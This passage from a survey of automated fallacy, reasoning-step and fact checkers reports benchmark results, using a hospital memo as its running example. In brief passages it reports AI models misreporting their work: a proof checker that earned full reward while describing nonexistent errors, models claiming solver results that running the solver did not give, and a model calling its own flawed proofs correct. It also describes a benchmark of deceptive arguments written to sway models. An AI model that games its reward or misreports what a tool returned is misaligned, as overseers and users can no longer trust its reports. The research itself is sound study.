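
Suppose the original comment is "My favourite talk-show host swears by this blood test, so hospitals should use it". A good checker would not flag the matched argument, which could cite a cardiologist instead. It would also not flag the wrong-scheme argument, which could generalise from a decent sample, as in "Our hospital compared 4,000 of these tests with scans and they nearly always agreed, so the test is reliable".

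ModernBERT flagged 58.9% of the matched arguments, compared with 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" class. It may have flagged more of the matched arguments because they differed from its training text. To test a related concern, a change of dataset, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on Reddit and tested it there. The gap widened, with flags rising from 5.7% to 62.0%.

The wrong-scheme arguments test another possibility, that the classifier reacts to machine-written prose. Gemini wrote both the matched and the wrong-scheme arguments under similar prompts, so its style cannot explain a difference between them. The classifier gave 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments the fallacy label that goes with the scheme they use, and 0.4% the label of the original fallacy. In the example, it would tend to call the comparison of 4,000 tests a hasty generalisation and almost never an appeal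 to authority. Averaged over the eight types, matched arguments received the original fallacy's label 40.9 percentage points more often than wrong-scheme ones.

Overall, the classifier flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments. This isn't a false-positive rate, because some of those arguments were faulty. DeepSeek-V3 had checked only that they stayed on topic and changed scheme, and when three people judged 40 of them, they found 31 sound. But even if a similar share of the whole set is faulty and the classifier flagged every faulty argument, it still flagged about nine in ten of the sound ones.

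Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. The first claim is well supported. The second may be a little too strong. A classifier that could not detect correctness at all would flag sound appeals as often as the fallacies they replace, and this one's 58.9% rate of flagging sound appeals leaves room for some sensitivity. That rate is still far too high for a tool meant to comment on sound writing.

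The effect also varies by fallacy. The gap was smallest for appeals to nature (10.7 points) and for false dilemmas, which offer two options when there are more (19.4 points). On arguments built from Argotario, the CoCoLoFa-trained classifier flagged 78.8% of the sound appeals to authority but only 3 of 44 sound generalisations. Such a checker is therefore likely to get the memo's appeal to a cardiologist wrong.

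Some of the flags would be right if Gemini's "sound" arguments contained subtle fallacies. Three volunteers, who had no part in designing the study and did not see the classifier's output, judged 72 matched arguments and accepted 67. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments from CoCoLoFa (56.6%), so faulty arguments explain almost none of the rise.

There is less evidence from text that wasn't written for the study. A deliberate search plus the random samples produced 13 naturally occurring scheme-matched arguments, and the classifier flagged 7 of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%. One of the seven was a comment citing the scientific consensus on climate change, which the classifier labelled an appeal to the majority. The classifier also flagged 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used none of the eight schemes.

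Singh and colleagues warn that 58.9% is not an estimate of how a checker would perform in use. A different generator or different prompts would have given a different number, and real text contains an unknown proportion of sound appeals to experts. The more reliable finding is that low false-positive rates on the existing datasets do not carry over to sound arguments that resemble fallacies.

### Language models on the same items

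Encoders are small, and training on a weak "none" class might have caused this behavior. Singh and colleagues therefore tested three larger models on the same items in August 2026, without training them on the datasets. The prompt listed the eight fallacies, and the models had to reply with only the name of one fallacy or "none", without reasoning first.

| Checker | Flags on CoCoLoFa's "none" items | Flags on matched arguments | Matched minus "none" under a yes-or-no prompt |
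|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

The rise was about 13 points for both Claude models and almost zero for Qwen. For all three models, the labels still depended on the scheme. Sonnet 5 gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 31.0 points more often than to wrong-scheme ones. The difference was 45.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and 25.5 points for Qwen.

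The researchers then asked only whether the argument commits a logical fallacy, yes or no. Both Claude models now flagged matched arguments less often than ordinary "none" comments, reversing the earlier gap, and Qwen's gap also turned negative. Singh and colleagues think the list of fallacy names in the first prompt explains the difference. With that list, a model has to fit a comment to one of eight patterns to flag it, and most "none" comments fit none of them. With the yes-or-no prompt, a model can object to a sloppy comment for any reason, while a carefully written appeal to a real expert may look good by comparison.

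This reversal complicates the idea that detectors respond only to schemes. If the Claude models did only that, they should flag sound arguments with a recognisable scheme more often than comments without one, whatever the question. It seems more likely that they can judge arguments to some extent, and that asking them to name a fallacy pulls them towards the nearest pattern. However, the reversal concerns the gap between two kinds of supposedly sound text, so it does not mean that the yes-or-no prompt raised fewer false alarms overall.

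Haiku 4.5 flagged more than half of ordinary "none" comments under the first prompt, which would make it a poor checker even without the matched arguments. Sonnet 5 did better on both sets. The researchers had switched off reasoning before the answer, so neither result covers a model that works through the critical questions first.

### Touché 2026

Touché, a series of competitions on processing arguments, has tried to build a better set of sound arguments. Its *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) takes Reddit comments from the 2021 dataset and includes a sound comment only if it resembles a particular fallacy. For instance, the data includes legitimate appeals to authority as well as illegitimate ones. Teams had to detect fallacies, name them from a list of eight types, and sort the sound arguments by general kind.

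Teams could use either of two versions of the comments. The base version is a tidied rewrite that adds context from the thread. The organisers also used the correct labels to write an "enhanced" version that would make the task easier. In their example, a commenter dismisses Honda after trouble with two cars. The enhanced version adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and that every Honda ever made is the same, which makes the hasty generalisation nearly explicit.

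Scores on the enhanced text are therefore poor evidence that a system can detect fallacies. The best run on that text in the Touché (2026) results reached an F1 of 0.957, but a simple system based on word frequencies reached 0.884. The best run by any method on the base text scored 0.807.

Each run's false-positive rate is one minus its published recall for the base text, since any sound argument not classified as sound was flagged.

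| Run on the base text | Fallacies flagged | Sound arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01 (first place) | 78.3% | 16.9% |
| st1-base (second place) | 63.5% | 12.7% |
| RoBERTa-large (third place) | 67.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | 17.8% |
| Run with the highest recall | 92.2% | 55.1% |
| Organisers' LLM baseline | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The organisers' baseline, an off-the-shelf prompt, flagged sound and fallacious arguments at the same rate, so its flags carried no information. The winning run did much better, but it missed more than a fifth of the fallacies and flagged about one in six sound arguments. Touché lists the run by name but doesn't state which model it used. The figures are consistent with a test set of 115 fallacies and 118 sound arguments, which would make the run's lead over second place about 12 items.

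The second-place team scored an F1 of 0.751 for detecting fallacies and 0.859 for naming them. Naming had eight possible answers and detection only two, so random guessing would have scored higher on detection. The lower detection score fits the 2025 debate results and the CoCoLoFa errors.

Even Touché's sound arguments may be too easy a test. Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa-trained classifier flagged 26.2% of the 473 as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary sound Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched arguments they built from Reddit. Sound arguments chosen because they look like a fallacy are apparently an easier test than arguments written to answer the fallacy's critical question. The items differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

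### Attempts to reduce over-flagging

Over-flagging was a known problem before the September 2026 study. In 2023, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote 14 arguments by hand, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. Both fine-tuned and generative models had trouble telling the pairs apart, sometimes because a sound argument shared vocabulary with fallacies in the training data. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence responded with the critical-question pipeline, which requires two models and expensive annotation. CoCoLoFa omitted a similar check on its data because of the cost.

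Navyansh Singh, first author on the scheme-recognition study, tried a different remedy in a paper for the student research workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper uses counterfactual examples, which are fallacies that small edits turn into sound arguments, to make a classifier respond to the flaw. Singh and colleagues later summarised its finding as a real and persistent bias. They avoided small edits in their own test because an edited argument keeps most of the fallacy's wording, so a flag on it could be a response to the leftover words rather than the scheme.

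The obvious next step would be to train a classifier on matched arguments and see whether it stops flagging them. Singh and colleagues have released theirs as Scheme Foils, but they used them only for measurement and say it remains to be shown whether a corrected dataset improves detection. Training might also backfire if the classifier learned to recognise the kind of sound comment Gemini writes, so a convincing test would need sound arguments from another source.

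### Models that fallacies persuade

If the checker is a language model, the text it checks might persuade it. *Truth or Sophistry?*, by Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), introduces LoFa, a benchmark that measures this kind of weakness by testing whether a fallacious argument can make a model abandon a correct answer. It does not test whether models can find fallacies.

The procedure starts with a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answers correctly (oxygen), it is next given the false claim that the answer is silicon, with no supporting argument. If it does not accept that claim, it then faces up to three rounds of argument, for example that sand is mostly silicon dioxide and so silicon must dominate the crust. The score is the share of these trials in which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after the third round. LoFa contains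 19,492 such arguments, all written by language models, covering 1,952 questions and ten fallacies.

On one of the four question sets, DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacious arguments in 90.4% of trials, GPT-4 in 70.9%, Llama 3.1 405B in 69.6% and Llama 3.1 8B in 45.0%. These rates varied widely by type of fallacy. Llama 3.1 405B resisted equivocation, which shifts the meaning of a word within an argument, only 19.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's lowest rate was 39.2%, for appeals to authority. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by 1.9 points.

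It isn't clear that models change their answers because of the fallacies. The benchmark uses DeepSeek-R1 to invent plausible false facts, which its writers put into the arguments along with true ones. The bare claim in the second step controls for whether a model accepts a simple assertion, but not for whether it accepts fabricated evidence. A model that changes its answer because a made-up expert cites a made-up survey has failed to check a fact, which is different from accepting a bad inference. Testing the same false facts in a well-formed argument would separate the two failures.

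The models tested in LoFa are also old. Shen and colleagues queried the closed models between May and July 2025, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The results are a reason to test whether citing an impressive authority changes a checker's verdict, but they don't show how often this happens with current checkers, which would usually be told to criticise the argument rather than answer a question.

### Whose writing the tests use

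None of these scores comes from arguments that an AI system wrote while answering a question or drafting a document like the hospital memo. People wrote most of the arguments. The Reddit data and Touché's arguments originate in forum comments, and LOGIC and the 232-fallacy test consist of teaching examples. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) adds Italian social media posts on migration, climate change and public health, with 20 fallacy types.

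Language models wrote some of the test material, but always to a specification. Gemini produced the matched and wrong-scheme arguments, but it was prompted to sound like an ordinary person commenting online and to avoid the citation-heavy style of an AI-generated abstract. The arguments in Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's corpus follow fixed templates for each scheme, and those in LoFa were written to deceive.

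Predicting how the scores would change on an AI-written memo is therefore partly guesswork. Polished wording alone probably matters little, since Singh and colleagues found that the classifier's false-positive rate rose only from 24.6% on Touché's raw comments to 26.2% on the tidied rewrites. The mix of arguments could matter more, because the fine-tuned classifiers did worst on sound arguments that use the same schemes as well-known fallacies. A memo that cites qualified specialists, trial results and standard practice consists largely of such arguments.

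## Checking whether each reasoning step follows

A step checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so it can flag the faulty inference in step 3 of the hospital memo without matching it to any fallacy on a list.

Most tests of step checkers use mathematical solutions that language models wrote. These solutions are closer to AI reasoning than the forum comments used to test fallacy classifiers. However, many steps in a memo are harder to judge than a mathematical step, which is usually either right or wrong.

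### From a trace to step flags

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that flags errors in reasoning traces. Apart from a separate check of factual claims, its process can be summarized as five operations, which apply to the memo as follows.

1. Split the text into steps. ReasonDiag treats each sentence as one step, but the memo's step 3 is easier to check as two: the detection rate (3a) and the conclusion drawn from it (3b).
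2. Drop steps that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". The memo has none, but in the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues used for testing, 859 of 2,030 sentences were of this kind.
3. Link each remaining step to its premises. Step 3b relies on 3a. It does not rely on the cardiologist or the number of patients.
4. Test whether the step follows from those premises.
5. Mark later steps that depend on a faulty one. Step 4, the recommendation to adopt the test, relies partly on 3b.

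Step 3b fails the check because a patient's chance of disease also depends on two figures the memo leaves out: how common the disease is and how often healthy patients test positive. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the test detects 90 of them. If 9% of the 900 healthy patients also test positive, that adds 81 false positives. Of the 171 patients who test positive, 90 are ill, or 53%. When the assumed frequency of the disease was 1%, that share was about 9%.

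The memo's conclusion could still be true. If half the patients have the disease and the test is wrongly positive for 10% of the healthy ones, then 450 of every 500 positive results are right, or exactly 90%. A flag on 3b therefore means only that the memo's reasoning does not support its figure.

The mark on step 4 means even less, because the hospital may have other good reasons to buy the test. ReasonDiag shows each step as a circle, with a red outline if the step depends on a faulty one and a green inside if the step itself passes. A reader who took the outline for an error in the step itself would reject step 4 too quickly.

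### Three ways to test an inference

The simplest method is to give a language model the question and the steps so far, and ask whether the latest step is right. The model can handle ordinary language and explain its verdict, but it tends to accept wrong steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024 were much better at recognising sound steps than at catching wrong ones. Models may be especially likely to accept errors in their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

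Another option is a process reward model, which developers train to score each step of a solution. They can also use its scores to reward another model for good steps during training, hence the name. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the score stays high through two correct steps and drops sharply at step 3, which contains an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow, so a low score alone does not show which problem the step has.

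The strictest method uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. A language model first translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas. The solver then checks whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) sets out this rule.

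For step 3b, the premise is that the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease. The negated conclusion is that a patient who tests positive has a chance of disease other than 90%. Both are true in the example with 171 positive results, so the inference fails. A solver can also return the figures that make both true, here a disease frequency of 10% and a false-positive rate of 9%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar use of concrete values as a "numerical witness". These figures would make a good note beside the flag, because the hospital manager could check them by hand.

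This rule fails when the premises contradict each other. Suppose the software gives the solver both the memo's claim of 400 patients and the trial report's figure of 40. These cannot both be true, whatever else the software adds, so the solver would pass every conclusion, including that the hospital should buy the test and that it should not. Ansari and Liza avoid this by first checking that the premises are consistent.

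### Unstated premises

People leave out premises that everyone knows, but a solver can use only the premises it is given. In an example from *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit. It reasons that Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023. No reader would object, but the solver fails the step because no premise connects birth years with ages, so the premises could all be true even if Charlie were 40. Flagging the step as bad reasoning would be a false alarm.

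VeriCoT has a language model supply the missing premise, here that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver then tests the step again. Feng and colleagues ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. A trace passed only if every step in it passed.

| Question set | Traces passed without added premises | Traces passed with added premises | Traces with a right final answer |
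|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 80.0% |

Without added premises, the solver rejected nearly everything. Even with them, about three-quarters of the BioASQ traces that reached the right answer failed. Some of those traces may contain real mistakes, but a manager would have little use for flags that appear on most good answers. Passing was a useful sign of a right answer on the logic puzzles, where 94.1% of the traces that passed had one. On BioASQ, 84.3% of the traces that passed had the right answer, barely above the 81.4% for all traces.

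Supplying premises can also cause the opposite error, letting a bad step pass. A model could add "a patient's chance of disease after a positive result equals the test's detection rate" to step 3b, which would then follow from a false premise. Feng and colleagues use another model call to judge whether each added premise is acceptable, so the hard part of the check again depends on a language model rather than the solver.

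The cardiologist's recommendation in the memo is a good reason to adopt the test, but it does not guarantee that the test is good, so a solver will always reject the inference. The inference would pass only with an added premise such as "cardiologists are never wrong", which hardly anyone would write. Solvers are suited to steps meant to prove something, like 3b. Most arguments in a memo are meant only to make a conclusion more likely, and a solver will flag nearly all of these as unsupported.

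Ansari and Liza measured how often a failed step is a real mistake, using human-written logical derivations that listed the premises behind every step. A solver tested 1,305 steps, and 230 failed. When the solver had all the premises in the problem, 191 of the 230 passed. In one of those 191 steps, the writer concluded that some German politician had sat in two particular parliaments, but cited only the premise about the parliaments and not the premise that he was a German politician.

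Those 191 flags are correct in a narrow sense, since the steps do not follow from the premises cited for them. But a reader would probably take them as a sign of bad reasoning. "This step also needs premise 1" would be a better message than "This does not follow". Of the remaining 39 failures, Ansari and Liza attributed 21 to human reasoning errors (only 9% of all failed steps), 11 to bad translation into logic and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's formulas.

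Translation can also let errors through. Ansari and Liza inspected 50 random steps that had passed and judged that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had translated 46 faithfully. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, found that translation can introduce incorrect assumptions. It also describes models that reported a definite result as if it came from a solver, when running the solver gave a neutral result. A checker that claims to use formal logic should therefore actually run the solver.

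### Linking each step to its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a prompted model finds more errors when it is given only the premises of a step instead of everything before it. A language model first identifies these premises, which are the earlier steps that the current one relies on. A solution with these links added is called a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. Finally, the software follows the links to find what the researchers call accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a faulty premise.

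In the memo, a model checking 3b would see the 90% detection rate but not the mention of the cardiologist. Leaving that out should help if irrelevant material distracts the model, for example by making the whole memo look authoritative.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the links raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o (2024) improved from 68.5% to 79.8% on school-level problems and from 66.5% to 76.5% on competition problems. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost about 5 points on the competition problems.

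The links helped most with accumulation errors, which a step inherits from earlier steps. In wrong solutions to the school-level problems, GPT-4o correctly classified 13.2% of these errors when it saw the full context and 44.9% with the links. For errors that began in the step itself, its accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. Readers would also see more false alarms with the links. On competition solutions with the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.2% to 77.9%.

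The same tests show that planted errors are a poor substitute for real ones. When GPT-4o was given whole solutions to the school-level problems, its accuracy was 75.3% on those in which it had planted the errors itself, but 53.8% on those with naturally occurring errors. Most of the reference labels came from o1-preview, another language model. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 of its error labels by hand and found problems with 5.

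### ReasonDiag and its users

ReasonDiag, from March 2026, combines premise links like those in PARC with a solver and a tool that retrieves evidence for factual claims. To test it, Chen and colleagues took 13 long traces from an existing benchmark, DeltaBench, and had ten people label the 1,171 sentences that made checkable claims. They compared ReasonDiag with two prompts that ask a model to find errors directly. All three methods used GPT-5.

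| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Simple yes-or-no prompt for each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| DeltaBench prompt, adapted to sentences | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

The figures are averages over the 13 traces. ReasonDiag found more of the errors than the simple prompt, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this tradeoff because a missed error can mislead users, while a false alarm mainly wastes their time. The scores cover factual and logical flags together, so they do not measure how well the solver did on its own. The scores in the last row are probably very low because the DeltaBench prompt, which was written for whole sections of a trace, fits this task poorly.

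Thirteen traces is also a small sample, and the results varied widely. ReasonDiag had higher recall than the simple prompt on seven traces, the same on three and lower on three. Its precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.79.

The lowest values came largely from inherited marks. On one trace, the evidence tool wrongly rejected a statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had retrieved a related but not equivalent claim. ReasonDiag then flagged 18 consecutive steps that depended on that statement. Across all traces, 44.48% of the false alarms were inherited this way. Inherited false alarms are easier to handle than scattered ones because a user who clears the original step can dismiss the rest, but only if the display clearly links them to that step.

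Chen and colleagues also interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 31, recruited from a university. Twelve of them used reasoning models nearly every day. In sessions of about 50 minutes, participants learned the tool and then used it to diagnose two traces, one from a mathematical problem and one from a question about baseball statistics. In the first, a student with little knowledge of AI followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it. In the second, another participant noticed that the model had first given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as established fact.

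On a seven-point scale, participants gave the tool 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. They gave a lower score, 5.44, for how clearly it showed errors spreading. One said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another said that dense links made it impossible to tell which steps were connected. Participants also wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence, and to help fix errors as well as mark them.

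The interviews had no control group, so nobody did the same tasks with the plain text or with the simple prompt's flags. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it helped them find more errors or that they recognised the many false alarms.

### Scores on step-error benchmarks

Benchmarks for step checkers measure different things under similar names. ProcessBench contains solutions to maths problems ranging from school to olympiad level, each labelled with its first wrong step or as error-free. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark's F1 score combines how often a checker finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution with how often it recognises an error-free one. A checker that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

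*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares many checkers on ProcessBench. The paper's own process reward model, GPRM-14B, scored 75.8. Among prompted general models, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9. Prompting a good general model therefore worked better here than training a special one, although GPRM-14B is probably much cheaper to run. Because a 2024 model already scored that high, ProcessBench may be too easy to distinguish between current models.

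PRMBench covers a wider range of faults, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. GPRM-14B led on this benchmark with 74.6, ahead of an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model (70.3), o1-mini (68.8) and GPT-4o (66.8). The other models are mostly from 2024, so the lead is weak evidence of how GPRM compares with the best models of 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also tested error detection outside mathematics, on traces of AI agents doing tasks such as shopping on websites. GPRM-14B found the earliest wrong step in 54.0% of the traces. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% when prompted directly and 45.0% when used within a purpose-built debugging system. These scores suggest that results on mathematical solutions should not be generalized to other kinds of work.

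Newer benchmarks use harder problems. Hard2Verify, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses alongside ProcessBench, draws on recent international competitions. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test with 888 university-level proofs written by language models. Experts judged each proof and located its errors. The models being tested had to classify each proof as valid or invalid and give reasons.

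| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

When checking proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid one but missed most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 caught nearly three-quarters of the invalid proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. A model's ability to write proofs did not reliably predict its ability to check them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but was much worse at catching invalid ones.

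Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed, so the models would probably do better on ordinary proofs. The gap between the first two columns is still a concern, because about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came without a sound reason. A tool that shows its reasons would be right to flag those proofs but could send readers to the wrong part of them.

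### Right answers and corrected errors

Charlie's case also shows how a wrong step can lead to a right answer. Suppose the model had written that he was at most 15 in 2023. That is false, since he could be 18, but the benefit is open to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent, so he qualifies either way. A flag on the age would be correct, but a reader who concluded from it that Charlie does not qualify would be mistaken. Any training method that rewards only final answers builds in the reverse mistake of assuming that every step is sound because the answer is right. Shao and colleagues give this as one reason for checking the proof itself.

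Models often make a mistake in a reasoning trace and then go back to correct it, and benchmarks differ in whether they label such mistakes as errors. Chen and colleagues report that DeltaBench leaves out errors that the trace may later correct, so they labelled those errors themselves. Under the labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step is likewise incorrect if a later step had to fix it, even when the final answer is right. A flag on a corrected step can therefore be right on one benchmark and a false alarm on another.

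A checker that reads a solution only up to a given step can mistake that step for an error, for example when the solution tries an odd assumption that later proves useful. Zhang and colleagues gave their model the later steps as well, which cut the share of cases in which it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. A tool that flags text as the model writes it would lose much of this benefit, because the later steps don't exist yet.

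A tool could also report when the model corrects an error. *ExComm* (2026) records both the step where an error appears and the step where the system recovers from it. The hospital manager can ignore an error that the model has already fixed, but an engineer studying where the model tends to go wrong would want to see it.

Even an error that remains may not matter much. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which break a proof, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They found that the first error in a proof was often recoverable and that the serious flaw came later. A checker that stops at the first error, as ProcessBench requires, could therefore flag a slip in notation and leave the serious flaw unmarked.

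### Checking the flags themselves

A checker can correctly judge that a proof is flawed but cite errors that don't exist. Shao and colleagues trained a model to score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. They found that the model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing nonexistent errors, because the reward didn't depend on its explanation.

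To fix this, they added a second model that reads the proof and the checker's report, then judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of such reports and made its judgement part of the checker's reward. The second model's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the same model supplied part of the training reward, the checker may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly, and the real improvement may be smaller than the rise in ratings.

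A checker might flag step 1 of the memo with the comment "assumes that cardiologists are never wrong". A second check would compare the comment with the text, find no such assumption and remove the flag. Checking a comment is easier than searching the whole memo for errors, and Shao and colleagues say the same of proofs. When they later used the system to label new proofs, they ran the checker several times on each proof and kept a reported fault only if most of several second checks confirmed it. A proof got a low score only if enough reports were confirmed.

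Kong and colleagues repeated checks for the opposite purpose, to miss fewer invalid proofs. Their system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. However, a false alarm in any one of them is enough to reject a valid proof. A system can combine the two methods by using repeated checks to find possible faults and second checks to remove the false alarms. Second checks examine only the faults that a checker has reported, so on their own they would do little for a checker like Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 62% of the invalid proofs.

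## Checking the factual claims in an argument

A fact checker is the right tool for catching the wrong patient count in step 2 of the hospital memo. It compares each claim with outside material, such as the trial report, and returns a verdict of supported, contradicted or not enough evidence.

Most of the accuracy figures below are for fact checkers tested on AI-written text, such as answers to questions and long research reports.

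### From a sentence to a verdict

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the work into extracting claims, retrieving evidence and giving a verdict. Many systems also restore the context that a claim loses when software lifts it out of the text. Step 2 would go through the process like this:

1. Extract the claim. "A trial of the test enrolled 400 patients" is already a single claim that is either true or false. Step 4, a recommendation, drops out here.
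2. Restore its context. "The test" means nothing outside the memo, so the software puts in the test's name. It also has to work out which trial the memo means, because a different trial of the same test might really have had 400 patients.
3. Retrieve evidence. The software turns the claim into a search query, collects pages and picks out the passages that seem relevant.
4. Compare. A language model reads the claim beside the report's figure of 40 patients and returns "contradicted".

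The date is also part of a claim's context, since a trial with 40 patients in January could have 400 by June. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found that the answers to 46% of their test questions could change over time, so they tied every verdict to a date.

The line between "contradicted" and "not enough evidence" depends on the checker's instructions. *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding date. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict is "insufficient". For a claim with several parts, the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) let one contradicted part refute the whole. A claim that a trial enrolled 400 patients at three hospitals would be refuted if the evidence gave a different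 number of patients, even if the number of hospitals was right.

Systems also differ in how they classify conflicting evidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) counts it as not enough evidence, while *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives it a fourth verdict.

Two early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), set the pattern for checking facts. FActScore split AI-written biographies into short "atomic" facts and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines the usual score as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. A text with seven supported facts out of ten scores 70%, whether sources contradict the other three or don't cover them.

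### Claims that lose their qualifiers

Suppose the memo's third step began, "According to the manufacturer, the test detects 90% of cases in patients over 60". A careless extraction would shorten this to "The test detects 90% of cases". If a trial in patients of all ages found 75%, the checker would contradict a claim the memo never made.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Adding the age limit would change the verdict here, but adding the name of the laboratory that ran the test probably would not.

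Adding too much context to a claim causes a different error. *Molecular Facts* (2024) examines claims that gain a second fact when software restores their context. If the extracted claim becomes "The test, which regulators approved in 2024, detects 90% of cases", a wrong approval date could cause the whole claim to be marked false even if the detection rate is correct.

The text around a claim can also sway a checker. When Niwa and colleagues gave six models the original question and the whole AI answer along with each claim, scores fell for all four smaller open models. One of them, LLM-jp-4, judged 54% of claims supported when given only the claim, its date and the deciding passage, but 93% when given the full answer, even though it was instructed to use the answer only to resolve references. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less.

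Sometimes the writing model drops a qualifier before any checker sees the text. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported material, most of which was not invented names or numbers. For example, the tools turned a senator's opinion into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. A checker that found the senator's words might well call that statement supported, even though the document shows only that the senator said it.

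### Wrong sources and wrong citations

A checker can work correctly and still fail if its source is wrong. If a press release misprints 40 as 400 and ten websites copy it, a search will find plenty of support for step 2. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives its fact-checking agents instructions meant for such cases, including methods for tracing a number to its origin and a four-tier ranking of sources.

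Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, mostly belonging to government bodies, universities, companies and established media. The list excludes anonymous blogs, but they acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish good pages from bad ones on the same domain. Such a list could also include the manufacturer's own website.

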